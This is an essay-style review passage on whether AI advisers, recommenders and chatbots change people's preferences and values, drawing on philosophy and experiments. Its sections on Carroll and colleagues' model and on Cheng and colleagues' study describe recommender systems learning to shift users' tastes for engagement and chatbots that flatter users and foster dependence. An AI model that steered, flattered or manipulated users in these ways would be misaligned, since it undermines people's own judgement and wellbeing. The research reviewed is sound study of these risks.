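But an AI companion has only the information its user gives it. It can't observe her at work or ask her relatives what she is like, and because it tends to agree with her, it may strengthen a false self-image that a friend would correct. People who are cruel to a companion meet little resistance and may conclude that their behaviour is acceptable. Leuenberger suggests letting users adjust how agreeable a companion is, but the people who most need disagreement may be the first to choose less of it.

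### An adviser that knows who you want to be

In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) describes an adviser that could disagree with people based on their own values. Some chatbots already have a fixed outlook, such as a Catholic one that gives advice on faith. Lang thinks these chatbots suit only people who already share their outlook, and that they can't change along with a user who starts to doubt it.

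Lang's personalised adviser would first learn about its user from interviews and questionnaires, and perhaps from her online behaviour too. He prefers to combine the two kinds of evidence, because behaviour is easy to misread and people don't always know themselves or tell the truth. The adviser would then build two models, one of the user as she is now and another of the person she hopes to become. All its advice would aim to narrow the gap between them. If she hoped to become a strict vegetarian and a generous host offered her meat, the adviser would answer with that hope in mind.

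Suppose she replies that she has no such hope. The adviser must then decide how to respond, a difficulty Lang calls the Anchoring Problem. An adviser that "drops anchor" sticks to the values she started with and may hold her to ideals she has outgrown, while one that "chases the horizon" accepts whatever she says today and may help her excuse a lapse.

Lang sees three possible explanations for her reply. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, her values may have changed, or she may still hold the ideal and deny it because living up to it is hard. "I never wanted that" suggests a misunderstanding and "I no longer want that" suggests a change, but people who are making excuses say the same things. In one of Lang's examples, a man believes that everyone should do whatever produces the most good, but he rejects this view when his adviser tells him how much money to give away.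 He may have found a real flaw in the theory, or he may just not want to give away that much.

Lang thinks the adviser should usually, but not always, side with the values a person has endorsed after deliberation. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery even though he believes it is wrong. An adviser that held Huck to his considered principles would have told him to turn Jim in.

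### Reasoning with the adviser

Lang answers the Anchoring Problem with co-reasoning, in which the adviser and the user give each other reasons and respond to each other's doubts. The adviser can find patterns in years of records, while the user knows how she feels and what has happened to her. She doesn't have to prove that a new value is good, only that she really holds it. If the change is sudden, important and unexplained, the adviser may ask her to explain it further before it revises its models, but it can't forbid her anything. If the evidence remains unclear, it waits and leaves the models unchanged.

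Suppose Mira has used such an adviser for three years. In June she tells it to drop nursing from its picture of her future, saying she has always been a visual person. The adviser replies that she never mentioned drawing before the spring, and asks whether its records have missed something. They have missed that she used to redraw the labels in her grandmother's kitchen so her grandmother could read them. It asks whether nursing has stopped appealing to her or whether she is dreading the night shifts. She says she has always dreaded them and planned to be a nurse anyway. "So what is different now?" it asks. She says that people came to the play because of her posters, and nobody had ever needed anything she made before. The adviser points out that she used to talk about nursing the same way. It keeps both plans in its picture of her and asks what she could do in July to find out which she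 would miss.

Mira's first answer shows that the adviser's records were incomplete, and her second makes it less likely that she is giving up nursing because it is hard. She still doesn't know which course she wants, but she has found a reason that could support either. Someone who thinks preferences are constructed might say the adviser helped create this reason by asking about it. Lang would partly agree, since he accepts that there is rarely a neutral way to present information.

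In *Are You Sure This is What You Really Want?*, Lara and del Valle (2026) propose a recommender that interferes less. It would ask users what they want to want and judge their answers only by formal standards such as coherence, awareness of the facts and openness to other points of view. The aim is to make people reflect, not to discover their true preferences. Lang doubts that any questioner can be so neutral, because something has to determine which questions it asks.

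### Whether people want an adviser that disagrees

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tested what people look for in an adviser. They gave 121 adults in Britain and the United States a questionnaire about their values and then eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or stay at home to prepare for a work presentation. Three chatbots gave advice on each one. For participants who valued caring for others above achievement, the advice about the birthday was:

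| Chatbot | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices across all dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the person's values in both | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Matches in the decision only | Go to the party | Turning up strengthens your reputation | 29% |
| Matches in the reasons only | Stay at home | You can't sustain a friendship if you overextend yourself | 40% |

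The participants most often said they would ask the chatbot that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. This is encouraging for Lang because it suggests some people would welcome an adviser that argues with them from their own values. But Park and colleagues inferred each participant's favoured decision from the questionnaire, and some participants might actually have decided differently. Some who chose the third chatbot may already have wanted to stay at home.

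The preference also faded when participants imagined using the same chatbots for new tasks, and none of the three was a clear favourite. Participants turned down all three in 12% of cases when the chatbot would only advise, 27% when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38% when it would act for them. All these choices were hypothetical, and the drafting tasks involved different situations from the others. Still, people can want to hear an adviser's opinion without wanting it to take over.

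### Who controls the adviser

Lang also wants co-reasoning to prevent value hijacking, in which an adviser supplies the values it was meant to serve. People often give machines more authority than the machines deserve. If the adviser told Mira that she was a carer at heart, she might believe it and act like one until it became true. Lang expects the risk to be greatest for people who are isolated or impressionable, or who consult the adviser constantly. Unless users choose otherwise, he would have the adviser use only text and state facts in the least biasing way it can.

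The philosopher Matthieu Queloz thinks these safeguards are too weak. In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), he draws on the "liberalism of fear", the political theorist Judith Shklar's view that liberal societies should prevent the worst abuses before they pursue the greatest good. Queloz wants to prevent domination, and a company or government could use a personalised adviser to manipulate people with much less power.

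Queloz adds that two parties can exchange reasons without being equals. In an argument about what Mira really values, the adviser could always tell her that "you felt differently on these 132 prior occasions". The adviser might still be wrong, but Mira can't search her memory the same way and may find its claim hard to resist. He also fears that personalised advice will turn political problems into private ones. A nurse on an understaffed ward, for example, might get help with her resilience when she needs more colleagues. He proposes that preventing domination should take priority, that the public should be able to contest the norms these advisers follow, and that some civic burdens should not be personalised.

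*Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (Lang, 2025) begins its reply with the adviser's design. Once paired with a user, the adviser would take in information only from her. Outsiders could then influence it only through the basic assumptions it needs to work, such as rules of logic and a theory of how values change. Lang agrees that preventing domination comes first and concedes that it would be hard to check whether a company had followed the design. The design therefore protects people only if somebody builds it, whereas Queloz is asking what powerful organisations are likely to build.

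As for the 132 occasions, Lang answers that strong evidence should be hard to resist. If thirty friends and relatives told Mira the same thing, or if she found the same pattern in her own journals, she should take it seriously. But thirty friends would have known her in different settings, and she could ask each of them what they saw. One system selected all 132 entries from one record. If that record includes her viewing history, the feed helped produce the evidence about what she wants.

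Lang also argues that personalised advice need not make people less political, since a user who cares about politics could use the adviser to think about it. He rejects compulsory civic burdens because an adviser that imposed them on everyone would no longer be personalised.

### Choices between options on a par

Queloz (2025) also objects that values don't form a tidy system from which software can work out the answers. Lang quotes Queloz's remark that a personalised model "seeks to predict what the agent must decide", and replies that co-reasoning leaves the decision to the user. But this raises the question of how much even a perfect adviser could contribute to that decision.

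Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, takes up this question by assuming an AI system with no biases that draws the right conclusions from whatever data exist. He uses a standard test of rational choice, which is to pick the option with the highest expected value:

Expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + …

Each p is the probability of a possible outcome, and each v is how much the chooser would value it. In what Villiger calls easy choices, people can in principle fill in all these numbers, and AI helps them do it faster and more accurately. For example, a good weather forecast improves the decision about whether to take an umbrella.

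Other choices are hard because the options are "on a par", an idea from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Two options are on a par when people can compare them but neither is better and they aren't equally good. Suppose Mira can't choose between nursing and design, and the nursing course then offers her £100 towards books. If the two had been exactly equal, the £100 would make nursing the better choice. If she is still just as torn, they were probably on a par.

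Chang says people can respond to such a choice by drifting, which means taking one option without standing behind it, or by committing. Someone who commits puts her will behind some feature of one option and so gives herself a new reason to choose it. Mira might decide to be someone who looks after frightened people, and that decision would make nursing the better choice for her.

An AI system can help with this. A conversation may lead Mira to a reason of her own, or she may find one in the chatbot's text and adopt it. Villiger thinks she can make a reason hers by recognising and endorsing it, wherever it came from. But if she asks the chatbot which course to take and just accepts the answer, she hasn't committed to anything.

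An AI system may also fail to detect that a choice is hard. Villiger points out that someone who commits to tennis over football will keep choosing tennis, as if she had always preferred it. An adviser that learned from her behaviour would record that she prefers tennis, but not that she made it better for herself by committing to it. It might then present the next such choice as already settled. Villiger suggests programming AI systems to flag possible cases of parity, for instance when the options offer different kinds of value and neither clearly outweighs the other.

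### Choices that change the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a further problem in her work on transformative experiences. People can learn what some experiences are like only by having them, and those experiences may also change what they care about. Paul's best-known example is becoming a parent. Before having a child, a person can't know how much she would value it, so she can't fill in the v for that outcome.

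An obvious solution is to ask people who have already been through it, and an AI system could gather thousands of their reports. Villiger sees a problem with the numbers. If a nurse rates her working life at 80, Mira can't tell what that would be on her own scale, because people's scales may start at different points and have units of different sizes. To convert the figure she would need a formula such as

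Mira's value = a × the nurse's value + b

and she could work out a and b only if she already knew two experiences that matched on both scales. Villiger thinks no such matches are available. Ratings in words, such as "liked" or "rather liked", are easier to collect, but people may use them differently.

If nursing would change what Mira cares about, she has to decide how much weight to give her present values and how much to give her later ones. She can't settle that with data, even with an accurate prediction. Some researchers imagine letting people talk to a digital copy of themselves that has "lived through" the experience. Villiger doubts that this would help anyone more than talking to a similar person who has really been through it. Mira has an aunt who could tell her about nursing.

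Brown is more optimistic and, following Pettigrew, thinks it is reasonable for people considering parenthood to find out how others like them have experienced it. He and Villiger disagree less than they seem to, because Villiger concludes only that AI can't tell people which transformative option has the highest expected value. If most of the nurses who resembled Mira at 17 had left within two years, she would be foolish to ignore that, although she couldn't learn from it how the work would feel to her. Nursing is also less of an unknown than parenthood, because she can spend a week on a ward first.

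### Patients who can't say what they want

The boldest claim for AI advice is that a system could identify what people want more accurately than they can. The clearest test of this claim comes from medicine, where some patients can no longer make or express decisions, so they can't correct a prediction or adjust to it.

When patients can't decide for themselves, many countries require a relative or other surrogate to decide as the patient would have. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that most people leave no written instructions, and that those who do often fail to foresee the situation they end up in. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites a systematic review which found that surrogates guess wrongly about a third of the time. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* adds that surrogates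 often find the task very stressful, and that the task matters most when no treatment is medically best and the choice depends on the patient's own values.

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the usual technical proposal to Annette Rid and David Wendler in 2014. They suggested surveying many people about their circumstances, their values and the treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model could then use the answers of similar people to predict what a patient would want. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version that would also use the patient's emails, blogs and social media posts.

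Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the personalised version faces a dilemma. If the patient's messages show what she wanted, people can read them themselves, with more context than the system has. If they don't, the system can only produce something that sounds like her and is based at best on what other people want. The first half is slightly overstated, since no family can read twenty years of emails in an afternoon. But this only supports using AI to find the relevant messages and show them to the family, not to speak for the patient.

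Villiger reaches a similar conclusion about decisions that would transform the patient. A system can't predict anything from personal data without a generalisation, such as "people who watch more baby videos will value parenthood more". It uses the patient's data mostly to choose which group to compare her with, so the values it predicts are largely the group's.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* says that research has not yet established whether AI predicts patients' preferences better or worse than family members and other surrogates do. It also reports that about 30% of patients change their minds about end-of-life care unpredictably. Even a perfect record of these patients' past wishes might not show what they want now.

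The philosopher Ben Schwan has gone further, suggesting that a predictor might help justify overruling patients who can still decide, if their decision conflicts badly enough with their deeper commitments. Success with unconscious patients wouldn't support that. We need a prediction for them because nobody can ask them, but a patient who disagrees with the prediction has already given her answer, and she may have changed her mind for a good reason.

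### What Mira found out

On this view, the feed helped Mira if it drew her attention to an interest she already had or was ready to develop. She can't tell which from the clips, but making the posters gave her some evidence.

The chatbot told her that she had an eye for design, which gave her a flattering description to live up to. It could have done more to help her find out what she wanted by asking what she had liked about hospitals and why she had stopped mentioning nursing. If she had answered those questions and still wanted to study design, then on this view the want would be her own, even though she might never have discovered it without the feed.

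## Do AI systems change what people want?

AI systems clearly change what people choose. If Mira's feed stops showing nursing videos, she will watch fewer of them, even if she still wants to watch them. Showing that a system has changed what people want is harder, because a new choice can also come from a new belief or a new set of options. In experiments, a feed has changed people's political opinions, and a month of daily conversations has made people more willing to confide in an AI. One experiment also found a change in the values people reported, but the change faded within minutes.

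### How a system can steer tastes when nobody intends it

Suppose a company trains a recommender to maximise the time people spend watching over a month. Using a kind of trial and error called reinforcement learning, the software tests sequences of videos on many users and learns to repeat the ones that lead to the most watching. Some sequences may succeed because they leave users with tastes that are easier to serve. For example, if the platform has far more clips about design than about nursing, a user who comes to love design will have more to watch. The software would then favour sequences that encourage that taste, even though no engineer programmed it to change tastes and nothing in its code refers to them.

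Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) modeled this possibility mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Engineers usually describe such a system as a Markov decision process, which has four parts: the states the world can be in, the actions open to the system, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function that scores each step. The reward function represents what the user wants and normally stays fixed. In Carroll and colleagues' model, it depends on the user's cognitive state, θ, which the system's actions can change. Since θ includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, a change in θ isn't always a change in what the user wants.

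In an invented case, a system offers Mira either an article or a clip at each of three steps in one evening. An article is always worth 6 to her. A clip is worth 2 under her old taste and 10 under a new one, and watching the first clip gives her the new taste.

| Step | Reading | Clips, scored by her taste at the time | Clips, scored by her original taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
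| 3 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| **Total** | **18** | **22** | **6** |

If the system scores each step by the taste Mira has at that moment, clips score 22 and reading scores 18. If it scores every step by her original taste, reading scores 18 and clips score only 6. More data about Mira wouldn't settle which method to use, because both reflect her tastes accurately. Carroll and colleagues call such cases "normatively ambiguous", meaning that no single plan is best by every taste the user could come to have.

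Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning generally use the first kind of score, because each click reflects the user's tastes at the time she clicks. The best choice then depends on how far ahead the system plans. Over H steps, clips score 2 + 10(H − 1) and reading scores 6H. Reading scores higher over one step, the two tie over two steps, and clips score higher over three or more. Over 30 steps, clips score 292 and reading scores 180. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for users who have two possible tastes and cannot return to the first. If the average score after the user's taste changes is higher than any average the system could achieve without the change, a system that plans far enough ahead will score highest by changing the user's taste.

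Systems that plan only one step ahead have their own faults, even though they may seem safer. Clickbait gets a click now but loses some of the user's trust in the platform later, and optimizing only for the next click does nothing to discourage it. This was one reason YouTube explored systems that plan further ahead.

### Which taste should count?

Scoring everything by Mira's original taste would protect her evening of reading, but it would also block changes she might welcome. Suppose the three steps are evenings, and the choice is between listening to songs she already knows and practising the violin. The songs are worth 6 each evening. Practice is worth 2 while it is a chore and 10 once she loves it. These are the same numbers as before, so a system that scored by her original taste would never suggest the violin. Most people would want the system to discourage the clips and encourage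 the practice, but it can't distinguish them by their scores. We judge them differently because of how each taste formed, which the model doesn't include.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot trained on what he wanted when he started. If he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Serving what a person originally wanted can also mean changing that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system designed to serve his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

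Another option is to score everything by the taste a person ends up with, since people often understand a decision better afterwards. By that measure, three clips score 30 and three articles 18, and even a single clip beats a single article by 10 to 6. A system scored this way is rewarded for changing the user's taste to match what it recommends. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings comes close to this, because raters judge a reply after it has affected them. Flattery and false confidence can raise the rating, just as a good answer can. Frankfurt's account has the same weakness when someone engineers a person's endorsement.

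The strictest rule Carroll and colleagues consider lets a system act only if every taste the user could come to have would rate the result at least as highly as what would happen without the system. If Mira would otherwise have read, the rule forbids the clips, because her old taste rates them below reading. But if she would otherwise have listened to songs, it forbids the violin too, because her old taste rates it below songs. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules and found that each either permitted objectionable influence or was too cautious to be much use. They remain fairly hopeful, because people manage to help friends whose tastes are changing without having a theory for it.

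### From a simulation to a limit on influence

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used simulated users to test how recommenders change preferences. They compared a recommender trained to maximise long-run engagement with one that considered only the next choice. The long-run system scored higher on engagement, 7.49 against 5.71. But when they scored the same choices by users' original preferences, it scored −0.08 against 1.99. They then penalised the long-run system for moving preferences away from where they began or where they would have drifted under random recommendations. Its engagement score fell to 5.28, but its score by the original preferences rose to 6.21.

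The researchers designed the simulated users to be more predictable when they held certain tastes, so the system could perform better by steering them toward those tastes. The simulation therefore shows that the mechanism can work, but real users may respond differently.

Kanwal and Tran build on this research in *Constructive Alignment*. They object that the strictest rule would often recommend doing nothing, and propose limiting influence instead. A developer would estimate how a user's preferences would develop with the system and under some baseline, then limit both the total difference and how fast it could grow. Kanwal and Tran also require that users endorse the result, but they judge this by the tastes a user ends up with. That requirement alone would approve Mira's evening of clips, so the limit on influence would have to protect her.

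How well the limit worked would depend on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a teaching system might be compared with a human tutor. For a feed, the baseline could be a random selection of videos, a list of posts in date order or no feed at all, and each would give a different estimate of how much the feed had changed Mira. Kanwal and Tran leave open the choice of baseline and the size of the limit. They also accept that some people's preferences already reflect discrimination or addiction, and that staying close to the baseline could leave those people worse off.

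### What experiments on feeds have measured

Most field experiments on recommenders measure choices. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one at the furniture retailer Wayfair, which showed personalised recommendations to 95% of customers and popular items to the other 5%. Personalised recommendations increased the diversity of what customers searched for and bought overall. But the customers' tastes may have been just as varied before, and the recommendations may only have made it easier to find things that suited them.

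Other recommendations work by changing beliefs. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) used a field experiment on a film platform to separate the effect of recommending a film from the effect of just showing it. Recommending a film raised viewing more than showing it did. It also changed how good people expected the film to be and led them to look for more information. A person can decide that a film is probably good without any change in the kinds of film she likes.

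Even a lasting change in behaviour may not mean that people themselves have changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. People kept using the platform more after the campaign ended, and the evidence suggested this was because the recommender had learned from what they did during the campaign and altered their feeds. Mira might similarly keep watching design clips in summer because her feed still reflects what she did in winter.

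People also click with their future feed in mind. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) found that participants behaved differently when they understood that their actions would affect later recommendations. Someone might skip a video she would enjoy because she doesn't want more like it. So a change in what people click, even a lasting one, is weak evidence that their tastes have changed.

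A few studies have examined tastes directly. *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (2022) gave people four weeks of electronic music recommendations. Listeners were more open to the genre straight afterwards, but a month later the difference from their starting point was no longer significant. This looks like a small, temporary change in preference.

Advertising research suggests how repeated exposure might change what people want. People tend to like things more when they have seen them before, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) cites an experiment in which each extra exposure raised ratings of a product by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The gain was only 0.03 points when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. The effect must level off well before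 the four hundred clips Mira saw, because the scale has only seven points, but it could explain some of her early interest.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The best field evidence on feeds concerns politics. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one and paid them to use it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. A total of 4,965 people completed the study.

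About 1,200 of them had been using the date-ordered feed. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several questions than those who did not. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They were also 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. The researchers found no effect on which party people supported or how hostile they felt towards the other side.

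Most of these are changes in opinion. The ranking of policy issues is a preference, but it could have changed because people's beliefs did. Someone who has seen many posts about crime may rank it higher because she now thinks there is more of it, even though she cares about safety as much as before.

People who switched from the algorithm to the date-ordered feed showed no comparable change in the other direction. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after it was turned off. An earlier experiment replaced the algorithmic feed on Facebook and Instagram with a date-ordered one during the 2020 election and found no effect on political attitudes. The same explanation may apply there, because participants had already used the algorithm for years.

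Mira would face the same problem if she tested her interest in design by taking a month off from her feed. If the interest survived, it would probably be more than a passing urge. But the feed could still have created it, since its influence could continue after she stopped using it.

Seven weeks may also be too short to change anything deeper. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, the University of St.Gallen's summary of the study, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identities. If so, the lack of any effect on party support is weak evidence of how ten years of using a feed might affect it.

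### Ten minutes with a thinking partner

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) looked for changes in values. They asked 200 American adults to advise people facing three real dilemmas. One was about an 18-year-old who wanted to become a personal trainer but whose stepfather wanted him to study law. After writing their advice on each dilemma, participants read short descriptions of people with different values and rated how closely they resembled them.

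Everyone advised on the first and third dilemmas without AI. Before advising on the second, 150 participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had told the chatbots to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend anything or argue for any value. The other 50 participants read a fixed, AI-written summary of the considerations on each side.

The researchers calculated how much weight each person gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, compared with social values, such as tradition and care for others. After the conversations, people's priorities had shifted towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than in the group that only read, based on ratings from 1 to 6. This difference of 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations is about as large as the effect of exercises designed to change people's values. All three chatbots moved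 people in nearly the same direction.

The shift had disappeared by the third dilemma, which took people about six minutes. Participants' social values had become relatively less important because their ratings of personal advancement had risen, not because they had come to care noticeably less about others.

If a value is a lasting principle, nobody's values changed here. The conversations seem to have affected which values people had in mind. A brief shift could still matter if someone makes a decision during it. Mira, for example, might submit her application five minutes after talking to a chatbot. The result also raises a problem for Lang's proposed adviser, which would learn a person's values partly by interviewing her, because Rahman and colleagues warn that values recorded straight after a conversation may partly reflect the conversation.

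The cause of the shift is uncertain. Many studies have found that commercial chatbots express values typical of rich Western countries, which tend to give more weight to personal achievement, and users may have picked up this emphasis. But the conversations also took about four minutes longer than the reading, and people may think differently about a dilemma when they have to type replies. Participants were advising strangers, whereas a 17-year-old deciding about her own life might hold her priorities more firmly, or might talk for longer and be influenced more.

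A single session designed to change people's moral judgements or values can have effects that last for weeks. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which people chatted for five minutes with a chatbot instructed to change their moral judgements. These chats changed their judgements for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. Rahman and colleagues also mention a 30-minute exercise, without AI, that changed people's reported values for at least four weeks.

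### A month of confiding in an AI

Evidence of changed preferences is stronger for chatbots that people talk to about their own lives. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, a study with OpenAI, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. At the start and the end, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, and whether they would with a human.

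| Topic of daily conversations | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Across all 981 participants, the share who would choose an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The change depended on the topic, since a month of impersonal conversations had almost no effect. People whose chatbot more often validated their feelings were also more likely to prefer AI afterwards. But the researchers didn't assign validation at random, so it may just reflect what those users had told the chatbot.

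In two laboratory experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After five minutes with an AI, people thought AI was more supportive than they had expected. Those who had originally wanted a human now rated it about as highly as those who had wanted an AI had rated it beforehand. Of the participants assigned to an AI, 70.1% said they would choose one next time, compared with 45.5% of those assigned to a human. This is a change in stated preference, and beliefs may explain part of it, since some participants had probably learned that AI was better at giving support than they had thought.

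Most of the 2,539 people who enrolled in the 28-day trial dropped out or didn't follow the instructions closely enough for the researchers to include them. The researchers recorded what people said they would do, but didn't check whether anyone actually stopped calling a friend.

### Wanting more while liking less

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that how much people wanted an AI's company and how much they enjoyed it could move in opposite directions. If people had only been learning that AI is pleasant company, the two should have risen together. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal calculations to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with its user. The warmest versions shared feelings, told jokes and showed a personal interest, while the coldest were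 formal and distant. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

At first, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Participants also felt less understood as the weeks passed. But their sadness when conversations ended grew by about 2 points a week, and faster for people with warmer versions. Warmer versions also made people more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. After four weeks, the researchers found no benefit to participants' mental or social health.

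This is the best evidence here that an AI system can change a want itself, because people came to want AI more while enjoying it less, and a new belief that AI is enjoyable can't easily explain that. Some of the effect has a more ordinary explanation, which is that people are often sorry when a daily routine ends, and sadness rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. But that wouldn't explain why the warmer versions had a larger effect.

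The result also resembles the mechanism in Carroll and colleagues' model. People often rate chatbots after a short exchange, when warmth is most appealing. Developers who follow those ratings could make a chatbot warmer and leave users more attached to it without intending to. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found more relationship-seeking behavior in the newer ones. Appeal and attachment were both highest at moderate warmth, and the typical model from 2025 was already moderately warm.

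### Advice that strengthens the first impulse

A chatbot can also influence a decision by supporting what the person already wants. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, published in *Science*) examined advice about conflicts with other people. Participants whose chatbot flattered them were less willing to repair the conflict than those whose chatbot didn't. The flattering chatbot's replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Yet participants rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

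People who have quarrelled with a friend may want both to be proved right and to make up. Advice that leaves out the friend's side strengthens the first want and gives them little reason to act on the second. Their intentions change, and probably their beliefs about who was at fault, but they may not want anything new.

This danger differs from the one in the model, where the system gives a person a new taste, and it may be harder to detect. A questionnaire about Mira's wants could give the same results before and after her chatbot praised her posters, since she would still want to be useful and still enjoy drawing. The praise might only have determined which want she acted on. On Frankfurt's view, this could still matter a great deal, because flattery can influence which want she sides with.

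### What would settle the question

To show that a feed changes preferences, researchers would have to rule out other explanations for a change in choices. Suppose they recruited several thousand 16-year-olds who had not yet chosen a career. For six months, half would use an ordinary feed and half would use one that gave many occupations equal time. All of them would then rank the occupations on paper, without a recommender. The researchers would give everyone the same facts about pay, hours and daily tasks, and ask them to rank the occupations again. Finally, each student would spend a week in each of two workplaces and say how much they enjoyed the work and how much they wanted to continue.

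| What the researchers find | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The groups watch different videos but rank occupations alike | The feed changed choices only |
| Their rankings differ at first but match once everyone has the same facts | It changed beliefs |
| Their rankings still differ after the facts but match after the placements | It changed what students expected to enjoy |
| They enjoy or want the same work to different degrees, and still do a year later | It changed preferences |
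| They also judge unrelated decisions by different principles a year later | It changed values |

The third row accounts for Della Lena and colleagues' point that people can have fixed tastes and be wrong about them. Waiting a year would help distinguish a lasting shift from a brief one. During that year, everyone would need to use the same kind of feed and start with a new account. Otherwise, their old recommendations and the accounts they followed could maintain the difference.

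Such a study would be expensive, but it wouldn't necessarily need a platform's permission. Gauthier and colleagues ran theirs without X's help because X let users choose between two feeds. Where a platform offers no such choice, researchers would need its cooperation or software that rearranges the feed on the user's device. If the results showed that feeds change preferences, people would still have to decide which changes to welcome, as with the clips and the violin.

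## Can people tell where a want came from?

People usually know what they want better than observers do, but they are much worse at identifying what made them want it. If a friend asks Mira why she wants to study design, she will have an answer, probably a sincere one, but it may be wrong. When AI systems shifted people's opinions or choices in experiments, most of those people didn't notice.

### The reasons people give

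In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe a survey in which they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it might have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

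Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by drawing on general ideas about why someone would make them, rather than by observing the cause in themselves. In another experiment, students judged a job applicant and said how much facts such as her looks or her spilling coffee had influenced them. Other people, who had never seen her file, guessed how much each fact would matter. Their guesses closely matched the students' reports, but for most of the judgements neither matched the effects the researchers measured.

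The stocking result has a milder interpretation. Someone who examined the pairs from left to right may really have felt that the last was the softest. She would then have been right about her immediate reason but unaware that the pair's position had influenced it. She couldn't have discovered this effect by examining her own choice, however carefully, because it appeared only when the researchers compared many people. Mira may likewise be right that she loves lettering, without knowing whether she would love it if she had never seen the clips.

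Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a great deal about themselves that observers don't, including their feelings, evaluations and plans. So Mira can know that she wants to study design without knowing why. This is enough for Frankfurt's account, which depends only on whether she endorses the want, but it is a problem for accounts that depend on the want's history, because she may be unable to report that history accurately.

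### Defending a choice you didn't make

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested whether people notice when they are given something they didn't choose. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in some rounds they used a conjuring trick to swap in the other one. People pointed out only 13% of these swaps at the time. Many explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. One participant said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

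*Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found much the same in 87 people aged 11 to 16. About one in ten noticed a swap at once, and more than half reported it afterwards. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 32 people in Singapore pointed out 16.9% of swaps immediately, but 75% had mentioned some problem by the end.

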